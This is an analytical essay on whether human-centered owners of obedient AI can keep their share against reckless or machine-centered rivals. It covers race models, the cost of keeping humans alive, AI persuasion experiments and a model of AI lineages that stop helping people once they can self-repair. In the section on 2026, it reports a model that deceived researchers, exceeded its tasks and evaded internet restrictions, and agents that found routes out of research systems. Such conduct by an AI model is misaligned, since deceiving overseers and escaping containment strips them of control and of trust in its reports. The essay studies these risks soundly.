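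Now suppose the rival's venture lets him grow three percentage points a year faster but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The cautious owner faces this danger even if she doesn't invest in the venture. The chance that anyone is alive after 50 years is about 61%. If the risk fell only on the owners who took it, it would gradually eliminate the reckless ones. Because it kills cautious owners too, reckless owners hold a larger share of wealth than they started with in any world that survives.

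In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, the rival's share of a surviving world grows from 1% to 4.3% in those 50 years. After allowing for the chance of ruin, the rival's expected share of the original prize rises from 1% to 2.6%, while everyone else's falls from 99% to 58%. Nearly all of that 41-point loss comes from the chance of ruin, and very little from falling behind.

People could protect their share by doing what he does. But if each of their 99 groups also started a venture with an independent 1% annual risk of ending the world, the hundred ventures together would have a 63% chance of ending it in the first year.

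People who are free to refuse a private gamble may still take it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved her a step and a half and paid more at once, but it also raised the chance that she would suffer a setback if she won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race.

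The planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups found no significant difference in how often they played unsafely. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafely if their opponent had done so in the round before, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these two patterns in exploratory analyses after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. If they hold up, a reckless rival can lead a cautious owner to take risks she was free to decline.

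### Wei Dai's button game

Wei Dai's objection to the constant-sum premise is based on a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. A values her own win at 3, B's win at 2, and ruin for both at 0. B values his own win at 3 and everything else at 0.

A moves first and has three options. She can press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that she wins and a 40% chance that both are ruined. She can surrender, which gives B the win. Or she can pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. To find out what they will do, start from the end:

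1. If both players pass, B expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
2. On his turn, B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, which beats 1.5 from passing and 0 from surrendering. He will press.
3. A can work this out. If she passes, B presses and she expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If she presses, she expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If she surrenders, she gets 2.

So A surrenders and B wins, without anyone pressing the button or running any risk. A had the same button and the same odds as B, so she could have copied him. She chose not to because she cares what happens to the world if she loses.

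Small changes to the game show which of its features produce this result. The table gives what A expects from each option.

| Version of the game | Press | Pass | Surrender | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's original | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2 | Surrenders |
| A values B's win at 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | Presses |
| A failed press gives the other player the win | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2 | Presses |
| B values A's win at 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2 | Passes |

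If A no longer values B's win, she presses at once, and both players face a 40% chance of ruin. If ruin is impossible, she presses even if she still values B's win, because one of them will win whatever she does. If B cares as much as she does, both pass and each has an even chance of winning. So A loses the contest by caring about the world only when ruin is possible and B doesn't share her concern. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply in that case, because the players' payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total.

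The result also depends on how dangerous the button is. If it succeeds less than half the time, B would rather pass, so A can safely pass too. If it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, A would rather press it than surrender. She surrenders only when the chance of success is between one-half and two-thirds, and this range widens as she values B's win more. If she values it at 2.9, she surrenders even when the button succeeds 96% of the time.

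The game therefore models some rivals better than others. A human-centered owner might think fairly well of a future run by another person, even a selfish one, so she would have something to lose by fighting him. She would see much less value in a universe that belonged to a growth maximizer with no use for it. If she valued that outcome at nearly nothing, she would be in the second row of the table and would press. She would then have a good chance of winning, but the contest would expose everyone to a 40% chance of ruin.

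### A race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

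A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In Dai's game, A has an enmity of 1/3 and B has an enmity of 1.

The simplest case is one where the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ. Finishing first instead of a rival is worth e × s, so the team gains εes/µ. On the other hand, it is now more likely to cause a disaster if it finishes first. Since it does so with probability 1/n, this costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

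s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Enmity lowers safety because it raises the value of beating the others. Extra teams lower it because each is less likely to finish first, and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

In most cases, disaster is more likely if the teams know more. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, sets µ at 2, so capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

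| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the strongest team gives up only as much safety as it must to discourage the second from trying to overtake it. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e measures how much each team dislikes the other winning. The leader therefore takes large risks when its lead is small. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak.

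There are exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, since a weak and reckless team rarely beats many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their results don't show whether the team that cares more about the others' success tends to lose. But we can solve the model for two teams whose enmities can differ, assuming that µ = 1 and that neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both have an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team succeeds 25% of the time.

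If one team's enmity falls to 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.78 and its hostile rival chooses 0.68. The friendlier team now finishes first only 40% of the time. But the chance of disaster has fallen to 28%, so it succeeds 31% of the time, more often than when it was hostile. Its rival benefits even more and succeeds 41% of the time. A human-centered owner might well accept losing ground to her rival in return for a better chance of success in a single race, but she would have to worry about her shrinking share over many races.

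In other models, cautious players have less influence. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology before using it against each other. In any equilibrium where nobody randomizes, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some of them fear catastrophe much more than others do. A cautious owner in that model keeps pace only because she restricts the technology as little as her rivals do.

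### What one careful developer can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same logic to three AI companies in the period between the first AI that automates programming and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

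If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partway, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

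In Gan's model, if all three companies published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because a company in their model learns how close its rivals are but still has a lead to defend, while immediate publication in Gan's model leaves no company with a lead. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, so openness would slow them less.

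These figures describe a hypothetical scenario, not real companies. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that the companies would race at the assumed pace. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of that effect makes them race at that pace. The danger in the model is also mainly misaligned AI, which is absent by assumption when every AI obeys its owner. That danger could return if owners accept successors that may not obey, as in the 90% gamble that Greenblatt's critic described.

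Some writers doubt that selfish actors have to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and raises risks that the country shares. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the right choice depends on the chance of doom and on how winning compares with losing. When doom is very unlikely and the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing, both sides would rather race than pause together. Dai's game is similar in that B stops pressing the button once the button fails more than half the time.

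But leaders may misjudge the danger, or hate losing so much that they accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Such officials would have an enmity close to 1.

### Accidents, sabotage and the size of the total

Christiano thinks deliberate attempts to cause extinction matter more than accidents. This makes sense if the disaster would also destroy whoever causes it. A reckless owner who would die with everyone else has some reason to be careful, and so does a growth maximizer, since it can't grow after its own destruction, but someone who wants a barren universe has no such reason.

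The argument is weaker when the rival would survive. An automated company that somebody set up and left running loses little if a disease kills every human, so it may have little reason to guard against one, and its carelessness could do as much harm as malice. Accidents might also be more common than attacks, because many owners want to grow quickly and very few want everyone dead.

Greenblatt replies that exceptions to the constant-sum picture, such as vacuum decay, are few. Dai answers with others, including large wars, which could destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over, and a race to settle space. He illustrates the race with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They divide the second in proportion to what each spends on the race. If both care only about their own holdings, each spends half of what it has and ends up with 0.75 galaxies instead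 of 1.

That is very wasteful, but it disadvantages neither player because their shares stay equal. The shares change if one of them cares about the waste. Suppose A values B's resources half as much as her own. She then spends less on the race, and B gets two-thirds of the second galaxy. A ends up with about 0.72 galaxies and B with about 0.94. As in the button game, the world is better off, but the player who cares about that falls behind her rival.

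Greenblatt thinks an owner can send a huge number of probes at nearly top speed with a tiny fraction of her resources, so using more wouldn't help. Dai replies that the owner could still gain by sending more colony ships, with escorts, even if none flew faster. Greenblatt also expects rivals to negotiate easily, since few of them will have locust-like values. Dai accepts that a deal may be easy to reach, as it is in his button game, but says that the player willing to risk ruin gets the better terms.

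Even if Greenblatt is right that the exceptions are few, a single one could do serious harm to every owner. An experiment with a 5% chance of destroying everything reduces every owner's expected resources by 5%, however orderly the rest of the competition is. But a reckless rival gains share from such an experiment only if it also makes him richer or stronger. Vacuum decay is a poor example, because nobody has explained how a rival would gain resources by risking it.

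### Who paid for caution in 2026

AI companies gave some evidence in 2026 about how caution can put a developer at a disadvantage. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model follows much the same rule when capabilities are public, since it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

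OpenAI had a setback of this kind in the autumn. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had canceled a model planned for October. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around restrictions on its internet access.

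The pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several routes to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this search took a vast amount of computing power, and that the company has since trained its best models without internet access. These precautions may set OpenAI back more than the pause did, because they continue for as long as training does.

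OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the release came nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the model's predecessor. OpenAI said Astra outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic was then days away from its stock market debut, while OpenAI had postponed its own until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

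If OpenAI's comparison is fair, the company stayed near the front despite two months of delay, so the loss looks one-off and fairly small. But Bloomberg doesn't link the postponed listing to the canceled model, and we lack the sales figures that would show whether customers left. Rivals may also have used those two months to catch up in ways that will take longer to notice.

The episode is also weaker evidence about shared risk than it seems. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a company that sells one may lose customers or face lawsuits, so OpenAI had private reasons to hold the model back. The risks that matter for the strategy-stealing assumption are those a company could impose on everyone while keeping its own customers happy. A company under pressure from competitors would have much less reason to delay a release because of those risks.

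### Measuring the disadvantage

Researchers could test Dai's argument by changing Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment so that the setback wipes out both players' winnings instead of one player's. If their opponent won, half of the players would receive two-thirds of the prize, which gives them A's values, and the other half would receive nothing, like B. If players with a stake in their opponent's success won about as often as the others, caring about the world would be only a small disadvantage in practice. The researchers should also vary whether players know about each other's stakes, since B's advantage might disappear if he didn't know that A had a reason to give in.

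The most useful record of real companies would list every delay for safety reasons, how long it lasted, how many customers and how much investment the company lost because of it, and when rivals made their next releases. The loss is one-off if rivals usually slow down too or the cautious company recovers its share within a year, but it compounds if each delay leaves the company a little further behind. The record would have to separate delays that protect the company's own customers from those that mainly protect outsiders.

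Measuring the risks that remain when every AI is obedient would be harder. Engineers and biologists would have to list the dangerous shortcuts still open to owners, and estimate how much growth each would add and how likely it is to kill everyone. A shortcut that added three percentage points to growth with a 1% annual risk of killing everyone would be a serious problem, while one that added almost no growth would tempt only people who wanted the disaster.

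## Keeping human bodies alive

An owner with human ends has to provide people with food, water, breathable air and a tolerable climate, and protect them from disease and weapons. A machine-centered economy needs only power, materials and repair, so it can run in a desert, in a vacuum, or in air that would kill a person. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats this as the main difference between settling space with people and settling it with machines, because machines don't need a habitable planet.

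When every AI obeys its owner, fewer rivals have the advantage of not needing to keep humans alive than in Christiano's original example. A person who wants only growth still has a body to protect, and so do the shareholders of an ordinary company. Only systems that somebody set up and left running, and owners who don't mind dying, have the full advantage. A selfish human rival has part of it, because he needs to protect only himself, while a human-centered owner may want to protect eight billion people.

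### Why the owner herself has to survive

An owner's AI may need her alive to tell it what to do with her resources. Christiano points out that "do what this person wants" is a short description of a goal only while the person survives. While she lives, the AI doesn't need a theory of what she values, because it can keep her safe, give her time to think, and ask her. If she dies, it has to rely on a detailed model of how she would have thought, and nobody can correct the model's mistakes.

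An owner could leave written instructions or name heirs, so a small group of survivors might be enough to direct the AI. Greenblatt's narrow claim that some humans keep control would then hold. But most human ends require many people to survive, and protecting many people is much more expensive than protecting a small group.

### What life support costs

A human body uses about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people need roughly 0.8 terawatts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, more than 200,000 times as much.

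Farms capture very little of it. Agriculture occupies 44% of the world's habitable land (excluding glaciers, deserts and other barren ground), according to Our World in Data's *Land Use*. That is 48 million square kilometers, or about 6,000 square meters per person. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025) gives the same area for 2023, 2% less than two decades earlier. Farming also accounts for 72% of the fresh water people withdraw, according to Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*.

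If this land receives an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square meter, people eat about 0.01% of the energy that falls on it. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would generate about 1,700 terawatts on the same land, more than 80 times humanity's current total energy use. Feeding people therefore takes little energy but a lot of land, which a growth maximizer could use for something else.

An owner could feed people on much less land. Livestock and the crops grown to feed it take up 80% of farmland, while crops that people eat directly take up only about a sixth. She might also replace farms with factories that turn electricity into food. If they were 5% efficient, feeding everyone would take 16 terawatts, less than 1% of what solar panels on today's farmland could generate. Nobody has shown that this would work on such a scale, but owners with very capable AI would have good reason to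 try.

People also need homes, heating, medicine and transport. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts for all purposes. If population and living standards stayed the same, this would become a smaller share of the world's energy use as the economy grew. After ten doublings of total energy use, it would be a tenth of a percent. But by then the economy would be using about 12% as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth, so room on the planet would be running short at about the time the human share became negligible.

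Heat could become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If new power came from nuclear reactors or satellites, an extra 2,000 terawatts would warm the planet about as much as doubling carbon dioxide. An owner who wants people to be able to live outdoors would have to stop at about 100 times today's energy use, move industry into space, or find a way to cool the planet. A rival that only needed its machines to keep working could use more energy until they overheated.

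### When people and machines need the same land

The economist Anton Korinek has studied what happens when humans and machines compete for resources. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats the two symmetrically. Each absorbs resources to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies labor. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes his comparison of humans eating food with machines absorbing electricity. Total output is

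Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

where L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labor, A_h and A_m are their productivity, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. Humans and machines between them absorb all the output.

Korinek asks which combinations of human and machine populations such an economy can sustain. If machines aren't very productive, each additional one uses resources that could have supported people. More productive machines can produce more than they use, so the economy can support more people than it could without them.

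The threat to people comes from scarce land and energy. As machines multiply, they raise the price of both, and people who own neither may be priced out, as in Kulveit and colleagues' harsher outcome. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek similarly expect any AI-driven growth explosion to end when production runs into limits such as land or energy.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also distinguishes a stable case from a runaway one. In the stable case, output grows fast enough to support both the AI agents and a large rise in human consumption. In the runaway case, the resources that agents use grow faster than productivity, and people have less to live on even though the economy appears to be booming.

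Competition for land can make the cost of keeping people alive grow with the economy instead of staying fixed. Suppose land rents make up 10% of all income and people occupy 40% of the land by value. Keeping them there costs 4% of income, however rich the economy becomes. If the owners who pay this cost reinvest only 96% of their returns, then by the time a rival who reinvests everything is a trillion times richer than at the start, they have about a third of the wealth that full reinvestment would have given them.

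However, growth on that scale would have to happen mostly in space, where the price of farmland on Earth matters little. Competition for land is therefore most serious when there are enough machines to use most of Earth's surface but they can't yet expand into space. Moving machines into space would relieve the pressure on land, but their owners would then have less to lose if Earth became uninhabitable.

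Property rights would protect people who own enough land to live on, but most people don't. The largest 10% of landholders operate 89% of the world's farmland, according to CIRAD's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure*. Korinek suggests paying everyone a subsistence income, reserving some property for humans, or steering technology in a different direction. Reserving land would keep food affordable even if machines could use the land more profitably. But if only human-centered owners gave up land for this, they would be at a disadvantage.

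### Attack and defense

In most wars between humans, each side wants somewhere to live afterwards, so it has a reason to leave some land, water and people unharmed. A rival without bodies to protect has no such reason, so military history may lead us to underestimate how hard it would be for humans to survive a conflict with one. People already have weapons that could make much of the planet unfit for civilization, and they have avoided that outcome mostly by persuading each other not to use them.

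Defenders also have to cover many weak points, because an attacker needs only one. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this the "many-to-one" problem. If a society has 100 weak points and each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Adding a second, independent layer that is equally reliable at each point raises this to 99%. But layers are rarely independent. A power cut could stop the air filters, the hospitals and the alarms at the same time.

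Diseases make the defender's job particularly hard because they spread by themselves, whereas protection has to reach each person. Malicious software can spread among machines in a similar way, but an operator can wipe an infected machine and restore it from a backup, which nobody can do for a person.

otto.barten and Martin add that a loyal AI would have to obey the law because its owner is liable for what it does, while an attacker's AI could steal money and break into computers. In return, the defender may have public trust and help from the authorities. Their answer is to combine many imperfect defenses, though a single successful attack could still be enough for a takeover. They conclude that nobody knows which side has the advantage, and that humanity could therefore be in danger even if alignment were solved. Their essay, about half of it written with AI assistance, mostly uses analogies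 and thought experiments because nobody has data on such a conflict.

### Shelter, storage and spare parts

A human-centered owner can protect a small group in a shelter fairly cheaply. If each person needs 100 watts of food energy, 10,000 people would eat about 19,000 tons of dry food in ten years, which would fit in one large grain ship. They would also need clean air, water, power and medical care, but these are small expenses for anyone competing for a share of the world. The shelter could keep some owners alive to instruct their AIs. It would not protect the billions of people outside, so the owner might keep her share of resources and still lose most of the people she wanted to spend it on.

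People could also have their brains, or very detailed records of them, preserved and be revived once the danger has passed. This would also keep the AI's goal short, because the AI could be told to restore these people and ask them what they want. But nobody has revived a person this way, and many people would regard being preserved as dying. Even if revival worked, they would lose the years in between, and somebody would still have to defend the stored brains and records.

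A stronger reply is that machines are fragile too, because they depend on power grids, mines and chip factories, and human workers still do much of the maintenance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that could eventually keep growing without human labor, but people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. A rival who killed those people before robots could replace them would lose supplies.

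Machines may also depend on people for money. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), workers' savings help finance automation at first. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it also cuts those savings and can run out of funding. Past a point called breakaway, income from machines pays for further automation without the need for workers' savings.

In space, machines are much further from independence. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that no existing system can repair or copy itself there without supplies from Earth, and roughly estimates that autonomous industry is 50 to 200 years away. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* predicts that machines' dependence on human-controlled resources will decline in stages, as they become able to make more of their own parts. This dependence would give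 people some protection for a while, but the protection could weaken long before machines were fully self-sufficient.

### A model of AI that needs human repair

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine how long that protection might last. They model lineages of AI copies that share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable a whole lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either helps people or uses all its resources to make more copies. Helping uses a fraction c of the resources available for copying.

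A failure occurs in a fraction p of cycles. People then repair damaged copies, trying to choose the ones that have been helpful. Lineages whose behavior leads to faster growth become more common, even though the copies don't plan or feel gratitude.

Suppose first that people always choose correctly and AIs can't repair themselves. If a fraction f of a lineage's copies help, the best value of f follows in four steps:

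1. In a normal cycle, each copy leaves m new copies if it doesn't help and m(1 − c) if it does, so the lineage grows by a factor of m(1 − fc).
2. After a failure, only the helpful copies return. If human repair yields h copies for each of them, the lineage changes by a factor of fh.
3. Growth compounds, so selection favors the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, p log(fh) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc)).
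4. This is highest when f = p/c, or when every copy helps if p/c is more than 1.

Helping people works like insurance, because it slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but saves part of the lineage when something fails. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10% in normal cycles, the most successful lineage has 20% of its copies helping.

The lineage needs less of this insurance if it can repair itself. If R is its own repair capacity divided by people's, the best share of helpers becomes

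f = p/c − (1 − p)R

or zero if this is negative. With the same numbers, the share falls as follows:

| AI's repair capacity compared with people's | Share of copies that help people |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 21% or more | 0% |

The autonomy threshold is the value of R at which helping stops. In this example, it is about 0.2, so AIs stop helping when they are only about a fifth as good at repair as people are. People also have to tell which copies have helped. If they are right less than about 86% of the time, selection favors no help, even among AIs that can't repair themselves.

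The table assumes that self-repair takes no resources. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose self-repair takes resources they could have used for copying. Such a lineage can protect itself by helping people or by repairing itself, and it does best by choosing whichever gives more protection for the same resources.

Suppose failures now occur in 5% of cycles, helping still takes 10% of a copy's resources, and people choose correctly 95% of the time. If people's repair capacity is 1, each unit of resources used for helping gives the lineage 9 extra units of repair. About 45% of copies help people if a unit invested in self-repair gives even slightly less than that, but none do if it gives slightly more. The lineage uses about 4.5% of its resources for protection in both cases, but in the second case all of it goes to self-repair.

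This switch might come with little warning. Steady improvement in repair robots could leave AI behavior unchanged for years and then end all help fairly quickly. Selection would take a while to replace the old lineages, but people could not reliably judge their safety by how helpful AIs had been so far.

In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs can't drive humanity to extinction if they can't repair themselves at all. As the number of people falls, they can make fewer repairs, and failures shrink the AI population until it does less harm. If AIs can repair themselves well enough to keep growing without people, the result can depend on luck. In 52% of 1,000 simulations run from the same starting point, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing.

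The strategy-stealing assumption concerns AIs that obey their owners, and an AI that obeys a human-centered owner would protect her even if it gained nothing by doing so. These AIs are not obedient in that sense, so the model is more informative about her rivals. For example, an automated company that relies on human technicians has a reason to keep their towns supplied with food and clean air. That reason could disappear once robots did the repairs more cheaply, even if people were still better at the hardest ones.

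Lo and Zhao warn that the model's parameters are hard to estimate and that the thresholds aren't forecasts, so the figure of one-fifth isn't a sound basis for planning. They also assume, without modeling production or consumption, that helpful AI makes the human population grow and self-directed AI makes it shrink.

### Measuring fragility

Engineers could measure how much energy, land and machine work each person needs for life support by keeping a few thousand volunteers for several years in a closed settlement supplied only with electricity and recycled materials. Economists could then track the price of these necessities as AI-run industry grows. If the price rises more slowly than total wealth, life support will take a shrinking share of that wealth, but if it rises just as fast, the share will stay constant.

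Public health agencies could test defenses without studying how to attack anyone. They could measure how quickly they detect an unfamiliar disease, how many people they can supply with clean air, and how long food and power would last if most workers stayed at home. Repeating these tests as AI improves would show whether protecting people is getting cheaper.

One way to test how much machines depend on people would be to withdraw the human technicians from an automated factory and see how long it keeps running. Its operators would record which breakdowns the machines fix and what each repair costs compared with hiring a person. The cost matters most in Lo and Zhao's model, because the switch happens when self-repair becomes the cheaper form of protection. If a factory could run for a year without people, but at three times the cost, its owner would still have a reason to keep them alive.

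## Manipulation of the human owner

A rival can defeat an owner without harming her if he changes what she wants. Her AI gets its goal from her. If he persuades her that nothing matters except growth, the AI will pursue growth from then on, and it will still be obeying her perfectly. (Threats are a separate problem, because they change what she does without changing what she wants, and so are mistakes she makes without anyone's help.)

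When an AI's instruction is to do what a person wants, anyone who changes that person's mind also changes what the AI is supposed to do. A system set up to grow and left running doesn't have this weakness, because its goal doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It would keep reinvesting even if a rival sent it brilliant arguments for spending its money on hospitals.

Losing owners this way can be much worse than growing slowly. In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, suppose both sides grow equally fast, but each year the rival wins over the owners of 1% of the wealth that still serves human ends. After a century the rival has about 64% of everything. When people instead grew one percentage point slower than the rival, the rival had only 2.7% by then. The difference is so large because the rival gains all the wealth that people lose when it wins over owners.

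The loss levels off if owners can change back. If 1% of the wealth still devoted to human ends is converted each year, and 10% of the converted wealth returns, the converted share settles at 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how long a change of mind lasts and whether an owner who recovers can get her resources back.

### Attacks, and values that argue well

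Christiano lists two failures that are easy to confuse. In the first, someone uses persuasion as an attack, choosing words for their effect on a particular owner. The second can happen without an attacker. Even if every owner's AI argued honestly for what its owner believed, values with good, simple arguments would gain supporters, and values that are hard to put into words would lose them.

A small experiment illustrates the second failure. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, researchers asked 375 Americans where they stood on nine moral issues and then showed them short arguments. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives. The institute thinks this helps explain why moral opinion in many countries has slowly become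 more liberal.

Owners with human ends have some advantage in persuasion, since it's easier to argue for protecting people from harm than for filling galaxies with machines. But a growth maximizer can avoid arguing for growth by telling an owner that the kindest thing she could do is put her fortune in its fund.

The owner may not find the truth more persuasive than lies. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), AI models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they were not consistently better at lowering it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. A hostile rival would not give its AI that instruction, so the owner would have to rely on someone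 correcting the false claims.

An owner may also be glad that she changed her mind, so not every change counts as manipulation. A reasonable test is whether she would still endorse the change if she knew exactly how it came about. She usually would if a good argument had persuaded her, but not if the facts that persuaded her were invented.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Most conversations lasted around 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something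 unrelated to politics.

The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

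| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages as short as a human's and at a human's speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words at a time with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

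The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

A fourth study used real money to compare an AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After talking with one or the other, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

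In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive by having 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Special training could increase a model's effect by as much as half. These methods also made the models less accurate.

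Two of the 2025 results are somewhat reassuring for an owner whose rival has more computing power or has personal information about her. Multiplying the computing power behind a model by ten made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and a small model with the right training could match a much larger one. Giving the AI information about the person added less than half a point on average.

### How long the effects last

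Most of the change fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 study contacted its participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity study, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

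Changes in moral views may last longer. In a small experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued for stricter moral judgments. Participants' average immorality rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed in the control condition. But two weeks is a short time, and the study needs repeating with many more people.

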